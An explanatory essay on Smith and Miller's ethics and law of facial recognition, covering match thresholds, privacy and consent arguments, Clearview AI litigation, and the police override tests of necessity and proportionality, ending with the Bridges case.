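# Marcus Smith and Seumas Miller on the Ethics and Law of Facial Recognition

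## The authors, their joint work and how facial recognition works

Marcus Smith, a lawyer, and Seumas Miller, a philosopher, write together on biometric identification, which uses measurable features of the body, such as fingerprints, DNA and faces, to establish who someone is. In *Biometric Identification, Law and Ethics* (2021), Smith and Miller hold that people have a moral right to control images of their own faces. Investigating a serious crime such as murder can override that right if no less invasive method would work and the intrusion is proportionate to the crime. They therefore think a national face database for serious crimes may be acceptable under proper oversight, but searching billions of social media photographs to catch minor offenders is not. In *The ethical application of biometric facial recognition technology* (2021), they call for legislation, public debate and judicial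 review to limit the technology to specific, justified purposes.

### The authors and their works

Smith came to the subject through forensic evidence and technology law. He wrote *DNA Evidence in the Australian Legal System* (2016) and co-wrote *Biometrics, Crime and Security* (2018). His Charles Sturt University staff page lists him as Professor in Law in Canberra. He also took part in the debate over Australia's identity-matching bills, which the joint works describe. The bills would have let agencies share and search passport and driver's licence photographs. In 2018 and 2019 he made submissions to the parliamentary committee examining them. The committee found too little oversight in the bills, and parliament did not enact them.

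Miller's work covers the ethics of policing and the philosophy of joint action, the study of what it means for several people to pursue an end together and how each is responsible for the result. His books include *Shooting to Kill* (2016), on lethal force by police and soldiers, and a 2018 study of dual-use science, research that can do both great good and great harm. According to Charles Sturt University's *Seumas Miller*, he is Professor in Philosophy there and led a European Research Council project on counter-terrorism ethics from 2016 to 2021. The grant for that project helped to fund the joint book. Charles Sturt University's *Exploring Ethics in a Complex World* (2025) also lists him as a Distinguished Research Fellow at Oxford's Uehiro institute for practical ethics and describes his recent policy work on military AI. According to HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, he also holds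 a visiting position at TU Delft.

Smith and Miller's first joint work on facial recognition was an article published in *AI & Society* in April 2021. They thought that most writing on biometric surveillance was sociological, and that lawmakers lacked an applied ethical analysis to build on. They examined Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom because those countries had adopted the technology more readily than Europe.

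The book followed later that year. Its first chapter uses fingerprints to introduce the ethical issues and Miller's theory of collective moral responsibility, which is responsibility that individuals hold jointly for an end they pursue, or ought to pursue, together. The second chapter covers facial recognition, the third DNA, the fourth how biometric databases are linked with other data such as phone records, and the fifth social credit systems and the future of liberal democracy. Much of the second chapter repeats the article, with substantial additions. Smith and Miller give a longer argument connecting the face to personal identity, and they set out necessity and proportionality as explicit tests. They also discuss the Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment against South Wales Police, whereas the article went only as far as the 2019 High Court ruling in the force's favour.

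Two 2021 papers in the journal *Bioethics* apply similar questions to medicine. In *Ethics, public health and technology responses to COVID-19*, Miller and Smith (2021) ask whether citizens ought to comply with phone-based infection tracking, and whether governments should compel them. In *A principled approach to cross-sector genomic data access*, Smith and Miller (2021) consider police searches of DNA data that people gave to health and ancestry companies. They argue that relatives have joint rights over genetic data because they share the genes. They also suggest that a universal DNA database might come about by accident if police gained access to health collections, and compare this to governments' attempts to assemble near-universal face databases from licence and passport photographs.

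DNA remained the pair's main subject for the next two years. In *Quasi-Universal Forensic DNA Databases*, Miller and Smith (2022) show that police can trace almost anyone through relatives once a modest share of the population has supplied DNA. In 2023 they published a further paper on forensic genomics and a book chapter on pandemic surveillance. In *Technology, institutions and regulation*, Smith and Miller (2023) then moved from biometrics to the regulation of technology in general. They distinguish producers, users, government regulators and "normative policy shapers" such as ethicists and lawyers, and hold that all four share responsibility for good regulation. On their account, institutions exist to provide collective goods, as police forces provide security, and regulation should ensure that technology serves those goods. The paper appeared in print in 2025. The university's list of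 Smith's publications, which runs to 2026, includes no later joint work.

### From photograph to match

Facial recognition automates the comparison of faces, which police were doing long before the software existed. Artists drew suspects from witnesses' accounts, and later, experts such as anatomists studied photographs and CCTV stills, measuring the features or judging the likeness by eye.

Facial recognition starts with a digital photograph. Software scales the face and aligns it to a standard position, so that a tilted head or a distant camera does not by itself make two pictures of the same person look different. It then computes a facial template, which is a numerical description of the face. Smith and Miller describe this step as drawing a contour map of the features and converting the map into numbers. In most current systems, a neural network trained on many photographs produces the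 numbers directly. Each number need not correspond to a particular feature, such as a nose or an eye.

The software compares two faces by calculating a similarity score from their templates. The system's developers choose a threshold, and a score at or above it counts as a match. A person can then look at the two photographs and confirm or reject the result.

The threshold determines which mistakes the system makes. In an invented example, a system makes ten comparisons and scores each from 0 to 100. Five comparisons pair two photographs of the same person and score 96, 91, 83, 74 and 58. The 58 might come from comparing an old passport photograph with a badly lit camera image. The other five pair photographs of different people and score 77, 66, 52, 41 and 23.

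| Threshold | False matches (different people accepted) | Missed matches (same person rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 (scores 77, 66, 52) | 0 |
| 70 | 1 (score 77) | 1 (score 58) |
| 80 | 0 | 2 (scores 74, 58) |

No threshold classifies all ten pairs correctly, because one pair of strangers scored 77 and two genuine pairs scored less. Better photographs or a better algorithm could separate the two groups of scores, but moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Which kind is worse depends on the use. A bank that unlocks accounts by face will want a strict threshold, even if it annoys some customers by wrongly rejecting them. A detective with few leads in a murder case may prefer a looser one, which would bring more innocent people to the attention of the police.

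Real-world photographs make the overlap worse. Smith and Miller list poor image quality, differences between cameras, ageing, weight change, make-up, cosmetic surgery, glasses and masks. These problems get worse when the subject is moving and nobody controls the light or the angle, as is normal for street cameras.

### Verification, identification and live use

The same matching process serves three tasks. Verification is a one-to-one comparison. A passport gate compares the traveller's face with the template stored in the passport to check that the traveller is the person named in it. Airports have worked this way for years, since the International Civil Aviation Organisation chose the face as the global standard for biometric passports in the early 2000s. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which police search a database for a face that resembles a picture of an unknown person.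 Smith and Miller draw on a 2016 report by Garvie and colleagues, who called verification "targeted and public" and identification "generalised and invisible". A traveller at a gate knows that the check is happening, while people whose licence photographs are in a searched database usually don't know about the search.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by in real time with a watch list, a set of templates of wanted or suspected people. In an early British example, a system compared people attending the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff with a database of persons of interest. South Wales Police later mounted a camera on a van for the same purpose. Almost none of the people scanned in such deployments are on a watch list.

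These uses differ as much in the number of comparisons they make as in their purposes. Suppose that one in every 10,000 comparisons between strangers crosses the threshold. A thief who tries a randomly chosen stranger's passport at a gate has a one in 10,000 chance of getting through. A search of 20 million photographs, roughly the reach that Smith and Miller give for Australia's proposed national system, would turn up about 2,000 strangers for each face searched. A live camera that checked 10,000 passers-by against a watch list of 500 would make five million comparisons and raise about 500 false alerts. Searches therefore need a much stricter threshold than gates do, but a stricter threshold misses more of the people the police are looking for. A score measures how alike two templates are, while the chance that a match is correct also depends on how many faces the system searched and whether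 the person is in the database. Smith and Miller's description of the score as a probabilistic measure that two images show the same person therefore needs qualification.

### Faces, fingerprints and DNA

Smith and Miller's book lists seven criteria by which engineers judge a biometric: universality, distinctiveness, permanence, ease of collection, performance, public acceptance and resistance to circumvention. The face does rather badly on some of these. It changes with age, and in 2021 Smith and Miller rated facial recognition as less accurate than fingerprints or DNA. They also point out that nobody knows how often particular facial features occur in the population. However, facial images are unusually easy to collect.

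Police generally need cooperation or force to take a suspect's fingerprints, but a camera can capture a face from a distance without the person's consent. Police can then show the face on the television news or follow it through a network of CCTV cameras, neither of which they can do with a fingerprint.

Large collections of face photographs also already exist. Governments had to create fingerprint and DNA databases specifically for identification, but they already hold photographs of most adults from driver's licences and passports. The proposed system covered 20 million Australians, about 80 per cent of the population. In the United States, the FBI's system gives access to more than 641 million face photographs. Private collections are even larger. Facebook held about 250 billion photographs by 2020. Clearview AI, an American company, copied more than three billion face images from social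 media and other websites and sold police a tool for searching them.

Smith and Miller consider fingerprints less invasive than faces or DNA, and they distinguish taking a biometric from holding it. An officer may have to force a suspect's hand onto a scanner, but the stored print reveals little beyond the person's identity. DNA can disclose health, ancestry and family relationships. It is also permanent, and Miller and Smith observe that people cannot change their genome as they can a bank account or phone number. They therefore set a higher threshold for infringing control over genomic data than for most other personal information. Faces disclose less than DNA, but people show them wherever they go.

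Large collections of DNA also exist, though they were not gathered for the police. Smith and Miller report in their genomic paper that by 2019 more than 15 million people had sent their DNA to the testing company Ancestry.com and more than 10 million to its competitor 23andMe. Investigators have used such commercial data to find a suspect through relatives, most famously in California's "Golden State Killer" case. Miller and Smith cite an estimate that a database covering 2 per cent of a population would almost certainly contain a third cousin or closer relative of any suspect in it. Their own, more cautious figure for full coverage is 10 per cent. This method still requires a biological sample and a lot of family-tree research, while Clearview's software can search billions of faces in minutes.

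### Their method in applied ethics

In their opening chapter, Smith and Miller explain how they think ethics should approach such technologies. Deciding whether a biometric database infringes privacy requires both facts about what the system records and who uses it, and an understanding of why privacy matters. Sometimes the answer is to redesign the system, for instance by allowing access only to officers who hold a judicial warrant in a very serious case.

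Smith and Miller doubt that the most general moral theories help much with this work. Under consequentialism, people should maximise the good consequences of their actions. Under a Kantian test, an action is permissible only if one could consistently will that everyone in the same situation perform it. They class both theories as "value formalism", because each supplies a form of reasoning without its content. A consequentialist who wants to know whether police may scan a football crowd must first decide which consequences are good. They argue that the Kantian test does little more than exclude inconsistent combinations of actions, and that a formal theory adds hardly anything once someone has supplied the goods or principles.

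Smith and Miller prefer to start from substantive moral principles, such as the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules, which include "do not kill", "do not deprive of freedom" and "do not deceive". They do not accept Gert's list as it stands, because it lacks rules against theft and fraud, and they suggest, somewhat tentatively, that it should not include a rule to obey the law. Particular laws are morally binding because they embody moral rules or achieve collective goods that people could not otherwise obtain. So a statute allowing police to search licence photographs does not by itself make the search right, and we can use ethics to work out what the statute should contain.

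Principles of this kind still need to be adapted to particular institutions. What a detective may do, for example, depends on the purpose of criminal investigation. Smith and Miller deny that this makes morality relative. It can be objectively true both that killing is generally wrong and that it is permissible in self-defence.

A consequentialist can reply that most consequentialists say what they take the good to be, such as well-being, and can then choose between competing goods by asking which option maximises it. A list of rules provides no way to resolve such conflicts unless it also ranks the rules, and privacy competes with security in nearly every police use of facial recognition. Smith and Miller fill this gap with judgements of moral weight, such as that the right to life generally outweighs the right to privacy, and with the requirements of necessity and proportionality.

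## The right to control images of one's face, and what counts as consent

### Privacy and autonomy

Smith and Miller acknowledge that privacy is hard to define and make only some general points about it. They treat it as a right held against other individuals, organisations and the state. The right covers the possession of information about a person, including images of their face, and the observation of that person, including their movements and relationships. A government that stores passport photographs possesses information about the people in them. If it also compares their facial templates with footage from street cameras, it can observe where they go and whom they meet.

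The private sphere consists of the information and observation from which a person has a right to exclude others. Smith and Miller base this right on autonomy, the right to decide for oneself what to think and do. Part of running one's own life is deciding who knows what about it. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness but keeps it from her employer exercises that control. If the employer obtains her medical file, he takes the decision away from her, even if he never acts on what he reads.

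People have this right even if they cannot enforce it. In the book, Smith and Miller point out that landowners have a right against trespassers whether or not they have built a fence, and that a woman in her shower has a right not to be photographed even if a long-range camera could photograph her from outside her property. Cameras capture faces without touching anyone, and the High Court relied on this lack of physical intrusion when it ruled for South Wales Police in 2019. On Smith and Miller's view, the lack of physical intrusion has no bearing on whether the right exists.

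Smith and Miller also argue that privacy has practical value because people need some freedom from being watched to reflect and make plans. Rivals who can track a politician's meetings may thwart the politician's plans, and voters filmed in the polling booth no longer have a secret ballot.

These points explain why control over the private sphere matters, but they do not establish what belongs in it. Someone could accept them all and still think of faces as public, like the colour of a front door.

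### The argument from personal identity

The article simply counts facial images among the things that privacy protects. In the book, Smith and Miller add an argument for doing so:

1. The right to control part of the private sphere can depend on how much that part matters morally, and especially on how central it is to personal identity.
2. A person's face is constitutive of their personal identity, meaning that it helps to make them who they are.
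3. People therefore have a moral right to control images of their faces, although other considerations can override it.

The first premise fits many cases. A diary is closer to who someone is than their shoe size, and reading it without permission is a worse intrusion. A bank PIN has nothing to do with identity and still deserves strong protection, but this is consistent with the premise, which allows for other sources of moral weight. Names fit less well, because a name is close to a person's identity, yet people have little right to stop others from knowing it. The same is true of a politician's voting record. Closeness to identity may strengthen a claim over something that is already private, but it cannot show that the thing is private. The argument therefore also needs the premise that images of faces lie within the private sphere, which Smith and Miller include in their definition of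 privacy without defending it.

Smith and Miller introduce the second premise with the word "evidently" and give little other support for it. Whether it is true depends on what "personal identity" means. Philosophers often use the phrase for whatever makes someone the same person over time, and in that sense the premise is false. A man who loses his face in a fire and receives a transplant is still the same man, with the same memories and debts. The premise is more plausible if identity means a person's sense of who they are and the way others know them. People recognise themselves in the mirror, and they show affection, anger and doubt with their faces. Smith and Miller seem to have this sense in mind, because they compare faces with fingerprints, which they say can pick out one person from millions but contribute little to making that person who they are.

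Even then, the conclusion is about images of the face, while the second premise is about the face itself. A stranger can keep a photograph of someone without changing that person's face. One could connect the two by arguing that people respond to a picture much as they respond to the person, which is why a humiliating photograph humiliates the person in it. This works less well for a facial template, which is what makes a face searchable, because nobody would recognise a template as a face.

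### Being seen, photographed and tracked

Smith and Miller consider the objection that people cannot have a right to control who sees their faces, because others cannot help seeing them and so nobody could have such control. They make three replies. First, a face is different from an image of it, so someone could have a right to control the images even with little control over who sees the face. Second, people can choose many of the situations in which others see them, and can hide or feign emotions once there. Third, people who meet face to face can usually look at each other, but a person whose picture circulates cannot look back at those who view it.

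The reply about images defeats the objection as stated by showing that visibility does not rule out the right, but it gives no positive reason to believe in the right. The reply about choice is weaker, since most people have to travel to work and buy food, and they do not choose which strangers they pass on the way. Mutuality does change when a camera replaces a human observer, but it is an imperfect guide to whether rights are violated. Someone watching the street from behind a curtain isn't being watched either, and we don't usually think this violates the rights of the people below, though the watcher sees only one street for an hour or so and forgets most of it.

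Smith and Miller hold that people in public have no right not to be observed but "arguably" do have a right not to be photographed. There is a case for this distinction, since a photograph lasts and people who were never there can copy and study it. But a general right not to be photographed would put tourists, journalists and bystanders who film police violence in the wrong unless they could show that something overrode it. Carl Szabo, a lawyer for an internet trade association, argued the opposite in an interview in NetChoice's *Who Owns Your Face?*. He said that everyone may take photographs in public and that facial recognition can be applied to them at once or months later, so it makes no sense to chase people down the street with a consent form. Szabo conflates taking a photograph with identifying the people in it. Even if a tourist needs no permission to photograph a square, someone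 who later computes templates from the picture and searches for names can be asked to justify that step, because it reveals who the people are and taking the photograph did not.

The example suggests that the wrong may have more to do with finding and following people than with their identity. Kaplan (2023) takes this approach in *To be a face in the crowd*, arguing that facial recognition strips video footage of its anonymity and lets whoever holds it build detailed psychological profiles of the people recorded. Two comparisons support him. Software can also recognise people by their gait, and few would say that a person's gait makes them who they are, but a city that tracked everyone by gait would wrong them in much the same way as one that tracked their faces. An unlabelled portrait in an archive shows a face as clearly as any police database does, yet it seems to wrong nobody.

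Identity explains other cases better than tracking does. Someone who puts a stranger's face on a billboard or into a pornographic video has not tracked that person, but the person can still complain about how they have been presented to the world. For police searches and live cameras, the power to track is the better explanation. Smith and Miller can accept this without giving up their theory, because their definition of privacy already covers the observation of a person's movements and relationships.

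### Strong consent

A right to control something includes the right to let others use it. Smith and Miller think that many agreements to biometric identification are too weak to count as an exercise of that right, and they define a stricter standard, which they call strong consent. They introduce it for companies' use of fingerprints and later apply it to Facebook's trade of free services for personal data. It has four conditions:

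1. The person is a rational adult who acts intentionally.
2. The person is reasonably well informed about what they are agreeing to.
3. The person can choose not to do it.
4. Refusing would not unjustly deprive the person of an essential good or service to which they have a moral right.

An adult who sets up a phone to unlock by face can easily meet all four conditions for consent, provided the phone also accepts a passcode and the maker explains where it stores the face template. A twelve-year-old with the same phone does not meet the first condition, and Smith and Miller do not discuss whether a parent could consent instead.

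A bank that requires a face scan is close to Smith and Miller's own example of failed consent, in which a customer cannot have an account without giving a fingerprint. If the bank also accepts a password or a visit to a branch, the customer is free to refuse. If only one bank among many insists on a scan, the customer can go elsewhere, but if they all do, refusing means living without an account. The word "unjustly" also matters, because a bank might argue that face scans are the only way to prevent a wave of fraud, so turning away people who refuse is not unjust. Judging that argument requires deciding whether the scan is justified, which consent was supposed to settle.

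Employment raises the same problem. Smith and Miller describe an Australian case in which a sawmill dismissed a worker, Jeremy Lee, for refusing to use fingerprint scanners that recorded attendance. He won on appeal because privacy law required his consent. They add that employers can avoid such disputes by making biometric collection a condition of employment that new staff accept before they start. That might satisfy the law, but it is hard to reconcile with strong consent if a person needs the job.

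Photographing drivers for their licences raises little difficulty, because they know that the licence will carry their picture and why. Few of them agreed to let police search those photographs. New South Wales permitted such searches in 2015 by changing its regulations, without requiring agencies to tell the drivers. Since the drivers were not informed and had no chance to refuse, their consent to the photograph does not extend to the search.

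Walking past a police camera is not consent. A pedestrian intends to get to the shops and may not notice the camera. A large sign would inform people, but walking past it would still not be an agreement, and those who wanted to refuse would have to avoid the street. Any justification for live facial recognition has to come from the purpose it serves, and Smith and Miller allow serious crime to override the right to control images of one's face.

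### Individual consent and public consent

Surprisingly, Smith and Miller end both the article and the book's chapter on faces by saying that citizens "should have consented" to these systems for specific, justified purposes. They probably mean that the public should consent through its representatives, since in the next sentence they call for public debate and legislation. If each citizen had to consent, anyone on a watch list could defeat the system by refusing. Such a requirement would also contradict their view that the right can be overridden, since overriding a right means acting without the holder's agreement.

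Consent of this kind is quite different from strong consent. A citizen who voted against the government that passed the law has not agreed to it, and children and foreign visitors had no vote. Legislation can authorise the police to run a system, but it does not mean that each person scanned has consented. A majority could also approve cameras that would mostly monitor a minority neighbourhood. Public consent can therefore be only one requirement among several, and overriding an individual's right still requires good reasons.

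The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog go much further, arguing in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019) that nobody can validly consent to facial surveillance. They build on the legal scholar Nancy Kim's theory of when consent is possible. According to slides from the Kantara Initiative, an identity-standards group, part of Kim's theory is that even if a person says yes, the consent is defective when the other conditions for it are not robust enough for the size of the threat to autonomy. Selinger and Hartzog think that consent to facial surveillance is defective because the risks of surveillance to the individual are too opaque to understand. They also argue that individual choices do not protect people's collective interests in autonomy and in obscurity, which is roughly the difficulty strangers have in finding out who someone is.

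Hartzog and Selinger argue that even a careful request for permission cannot obtain real consent to facial recognition. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered it to obtain users' express consent to facial recognition. Hartzog recounts in *Why You Can't Really Consent to Facebook's Facial Recognition* that the company then switched the feature off by default for new users. Hartzog and Selinger gave Facebook some credit for this but thought the offer too tainted for anyone truly to agree to it. Smith and Miller, by contrast, object that Facebook lacks strong consent, which implies that a better offer could obtain it.

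If the argument from opaque risks applied to every use of facial recognition, it would also count against patients' consent to operations whose risks they only partly understand. Smith and Miller ask that people be reasonably informed, not that they know everything. The argument is strong for a database that its owner can sell, link to other records or search with better software in ten years, because its uses have no clear limits. It is weaker for a face unlock that keeps the template on the phone, where the limits are fairly clear.

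The collective argument is harder for Smith and Miller to answer. If a shop offers to recognise only customers who have opted in, its camera must still compute a template for everyone who enters to find out who has, so some customers' consent exposes the others to scanning. Smaller effects may also add up. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, describes how minor intrusions, including phones that unlock by face, gradually accustom a society to being watched. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, concludes that only a ban is enough.

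The failure of individual consent is not enough to justify a ban, since people do not individually consent to speed cameras or tax audits either. But someone then has to decide on behalf of everyone affected, and public consent through legislation is one way to do that. Legislators may understand the risks no better than users do, so they have reason to authorise narrow uses and revisit them.

Smith and Miller accept that one person's consent may not be enough when the data are genetic. They hold that people have a joint right to a good when each has a right to it, nobody else does, and each person's right depends on the rights of the others. A woman who gives her DNA to the police also gives them part of her brother's. She may therefore need the agreement of all or most of the relatives concerned, although Smith and Miller would let her take a test for a hereditary disease without asking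 them. In a murder investigation, the relatives' responsibility to help the police may override the joint right, but the relatives keep a right to have the data destroyed after the investigation and trial. The right to a facial image, in contrast, belongs to one person. Faces may still raise a similar problem in the case of the shop camera, because it records everyone who comes through the door.

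### Clearview AI

Clearview AI copies photographs from websites and sells searches of them, which raises questions about both the right to control images of one's face and what counts as consent. A customer who uploads a picture of an unknown person gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Writing for a US federal appeals court in *In re Clearview AI*, Hamilton (2026) notes that a search can reveal a person's name, relationships, and political and religious affiliations.

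None of the people in the database gave strong consent. Those who posted their own photographs intended to show them to friends or the public, and did not know that a company would make templates from them. Others are in the database because a friend or a newspaper posted their picture. On Smith and Miller's account, putting a photograph online does not give up control over every later use of it, just as telling a doctor about an illness does not release the information to employers.

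A *New York Times* exposé made Clearview widely known in January 2020. Twitter, Facebook and the state of New Jersey told it to stop, and several groups of plaintiffs sued. Smith and Miller describe one class action in California, in which the plaintiffs alleged that Clearview had taken their images without consent and against the websites' terms of use, had broken privacy statutes in California and Illinois, and had sold access to their biometric data. They claimed that this had reduced the value of the data and put their privacy at risk.

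Smith and Miller call such searches "clearly unacceptable" for minor offences, but they leave open whether police might use the same database to find a murderer. If the wrong lies in building the database without consent, a later good use might outweigh that wrong but does not remove it. They worry more about reported customers such as banks and retailers than about the police, and they predict that the law will restrict private sales more readily than police use.

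That prediction has held up well in the United States. In 2022, Clearview settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access, except in compliance with the Illinois biometric privacy act. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out. According to Hamilton, Clearview's only customers now are government agencies and their contractors.

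The consolidated class actions have achieved less. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the parties agreed in 2023 that the class would receive the value of a 23 per cent stake in the company if it was sold or went public, with a cash alternative based on its revenue. Illinois residents would each get ten shares of the settlement money, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else in the country one. A district court approved the settlement in March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that a group of states objected that Clearview could keep using people's faces, and asked at least for a nationwide opt-out.

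In July 2026 the appeals court set the settlement aside because nobody had separately represented the people who would get a single share. The court saw no inherent problem in a deal that paid people and left the database running. It also considered the nationwide claim weak, since Clearview had used photographs that were already public. The deal would have compensated people for losing control of their images without restoring that control, and it would have given them a financial interest in the company's growth.

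Clearview's database has grown about twentyfold, from the three billion images that Smith and Miller reported to more than 60 billion, according to National Law Review's *First BIPA litigation class members receive equity Clearview AI*. Vlačihová, in the Czech news article *60 miliard tváří*, also gives a figure of 60 billion and judges that European efforts to enforce data protection law against the company are going badly. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview was testing a tool that uses a face to find a person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts.

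In Britain, part of the dispute is whether Clearview observes people or only stores their pictures. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) recounts that the data protection regulator fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A lower tribunal found for Clearview, ruling that its work for foreign police and government bodies fell outside the scope of the data protection law. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* explains that the Upper Tribunal also held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, because it gathers and sorts "behaviourally rich" images, such as pictures of people drinking, smoking or attending a match. This reasoning fits the view that tracking is the main wrong, since it concerns what the pictures reveal about people's lives.

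The ruling settled only that the British regulator had jurisdiction. Slaughter and May's *London calling* notes that the Upper Tribunal returned the case to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law, and in December 2025 the company received permission to appeal. Clearview was still contesting the case in October 2026, when Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* its argument that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could put it out of business.

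## When police may override privacy: serious crime, necessity and proportionality

### Security as a set of rights

Smith and Miller use "security" to mean protection against harm that somebody intends. They distinguish it from safety, which is what a flood threatens, though they admit that the line is blurred. The word can refer to national security, law and order in a community, or the confidentiality of an organisation's files. For an individual, it means freedom from threats to life, liberty or personal property, and they hold that people have a human right to all three.

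Smith and Miller reject the common view that privacy belongs to individuals, security belongs to the community, and governments trade one for the other. Murder violates the victim's right to life, which is at least as personal as privacy. Facial recognition can also help or harm either privacy or security. A criminal might steal biometric data to impersonate someone, while a face check can keep intruders out of confidential records.

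In their chapter on DNA, Smith and Miller add that more security does not always mean less autonomy. They imagine police holding the DNA of everyone with a record of serious crime. These offenders lose some control over their data, but they are few and commit a large share of serious crimes. If the database helps police catch or deter them, it may increase autonomy overall by protecting many potential victims from rape, domestic violence and grievous bodily harm, which are largely attacks on a person's power to run their own life.

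The example is persuasive partly because the people who lose out have committed serious crimes. A street camera intrudes on everyone who walks past, so its defenders need evidence that it prevents enough crime to justify the intrusion. Although Smith and Miller reject a trade-off, they still ask where privacy and security are "appropriately balanced", but they want to weigh particular rights in particular cases.

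### The override argument

The argument that police may sometimes override the right to control images of one's face runs as follows:

1. The right to privacy, including control over images of one's face, is not absolute.
2. The right to life is generally weightier than the right to privacy.
3. Security can therefore override privacy in some circumstances, such as when lives are at risk.
4. Police may use facial recognition for this purpose only if it is effective, no less invasive means would suffice (necessity), and the intrusion is not excessive for the good it secures (proportionality).
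5. A search for a murderer or suspected terrorist, conducted under warrant, can meet these conditions. Intrusive surveillance of a suspected petty thief might not, even if it worked very well.

Suppose detectives have a CCTV still of a man leaving a murder scene. If a neighbour has already named him, they do not need to search millions of licence photographs. If nobody recognises him, the search may be necessary. If he had stolen a bicycle instead, the search might be just as necessary for finding him, but it would be out of proportion to the crime. If the still is too blurred to produce useful candidates, the intrusion is unjustified because the search would not help identify him.

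Smith and Miller apply the same tests to whole systems. They think a low-level terrorist threat might not justify a face database of all citizens, because the citizens' combined privacy carries great weight. So the right to life does not always override the right to privacy, even though it outweighs privacy when only one person's life and one person's privacy are at stake.

The second premise does not quite fit the murder case, because the victim is already dead and finding the killer cannot protect that person's life. It may protect others, if the killer would kill again or if the prospect of arrest deters people, and one could also appeal to justice for the victim. Many offences that Smith and Miller count as serious, such as major frauds, threaten nobody's life. For these, the argument has to rest on their wider account of security, and it is much less obvious that a right to property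 outweighs a right to privacy.

### The three-year threshold

In a footnote, Smith and Miller define a serious crime as an offence punishable by three or more years in prison. They give shoplifting as an example of a lesser crime, for which facial recognition would be disproportionate.

Taken literally, the rule treats shoplifting as a serious crime in two of the places Smith and Miller discuss, which does not fit the example. England has no separate offence of shoplifting. A shoplifter there commits theft, for which the Theft Act 1968 sets a maximum of seven years in prison. In New South Wales, the Crimes Act 1900 sets a maximum of five years for larceny.

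England had a partial exception when Smith and Miller were writing. In 2014 Parliament reduced the maximum sentence to six months for most thefts from shops of goods worth £200 or less, so the rule would have excluded those thefts but not the theft of a £250 coat. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to abolish the exception. In New South Wales larceny is punishable by up to five years in prison, although the local courts that hear most shoplifting cases usually cannot impose more than two years for one offence.

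Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. In England, inflicting grievous bodily harm without intending harm that serious carries a maximum of five years, while theft carries seven. Any threshold low enough to include this assault would therefore also include theft. Maximum penalties have to cover the worst instance of an offence, and theft ranges from stealing a chocolate bar to stealing a van full of jewellery.

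A statute could instead list offences by name or set a minimum value for thefts. Smith and Miller could also keep the three-year rule as a first test and rely on proportionality to exclude minor thefts that meet it. This would preserve their judgement about shoplifting, but police or judges would have to assess the harm in each case, a task that a fixed threshold was supposed to simplify.

### Collective responsibility and free-riding

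Smith and Miller also argue that citizens have some responsibility to help the police, drawing on Miller's theory of joint action. In this theory, two or more people act jointly when each intentionally does their part, believing correctly that together they will achieve an end they share. In a murder investigation, for example, one officer interviews suspects, another collects fingerprints and a third searches a database. Each is responsible for their own work and, jointly with the others, for catching the killer.

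People can be jointly responsible for an outcome even if no one person's contribution was necessary for it. In one of Smith and Miller's examples, six men stab a seventh, each knowing that one wound will not kill him but four will. Each man is fully responsible for the murder, jointly with the other five. Members of a large investigation usually have only partial responsibility for its result because each contributes little.

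Smith and Miller treat security as a collective good that the people who enjoy it ought to help provide. They apply this to fingerprinting at borders. A traveller who benefits from the security that a fingerprint database provides, but refuses to give a print, is free-riding, because others bear the burden of providing a good that the traveller enjoys. They allow that refusal might be justified if some people bore greater burdens than others or if the demand violated their rights. They also think that people sometimes owe a minor sacrifice for a greater good that does not benefit them.

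The argument applies well to a passport gate that checks faces, because the traveller has chosen to cross the border, knows about the check and gives up little. It applies less well to a street camera. Smith and Miller's case for fingerprints assumes that taking them is not particularly invasive, and they consider the use of faces more invasive. Pedestrians also do nothing that resembles joint action, and many do not know that they are contributing. Robert Nozick objected to fairness arguments of this kind because, he argued, people owe nothing for benefits that others thrust upon them. A traveller can be said to accept the benefits of border control, but a pedestrian has hardly accepted the benefits of a street camera.

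Smith and Miller deny that the argument supports universal databases. A person may have a duty to give the police a fingerprint to rule themselves out of a particular crime, but the police do not need to keep the print afterwards. Smith and Miller also hold that the duty to supply DNA arises case by case. A database of travellers has a specific purpose, border control, and does not cover everyone.

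Still, the free-rider argument could be extended to a universal database. If such a database prevented more crime, everyone would benefit, and anyone who refused to join would be free-riding too. Collective responsibility gives people a reason to contribute but doesn't determine how much they must give. That limit has to come from proportionality, especially the danger of giving the state so much power over its citizens.

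### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the first major British court case on live facial recognition. South Wales Police had mounted a camera on a van and compared passers-by with a watch list. Bridges, who was not on any watch list, said the system had scanned him twice, on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He argued that the police had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Public authorities may interfere with this right only in accordance with the law and where necessary for purposes such as preventing crime.

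In 2019 the High Court agreed that the scanning interfered with Bridges's rights but held that the police had justified the interference. The judges thought the scanning was no more intrusive than ordinary CCTV and, unlike entering a home or taking fingerprints, involved no trespass or force. They also saw no need for a new statute, because legislation, codes of practice and the force's own policies already regulated the system.

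The Court of Appeal reversed this ruling in August 2020, holding that the legal framework left too much discretion to individual officers. Holgate and Farbey (2026) summarise the Court of Appeal's reasons in a later High Court judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The watch list categories for suspects and people wanted on a warrant were clear enough, but the force could also add "other persons where intelligence is required", which might mean almost anyone. None of the force's documents contained criteria for where the cameras could go. The Court of Appeal also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

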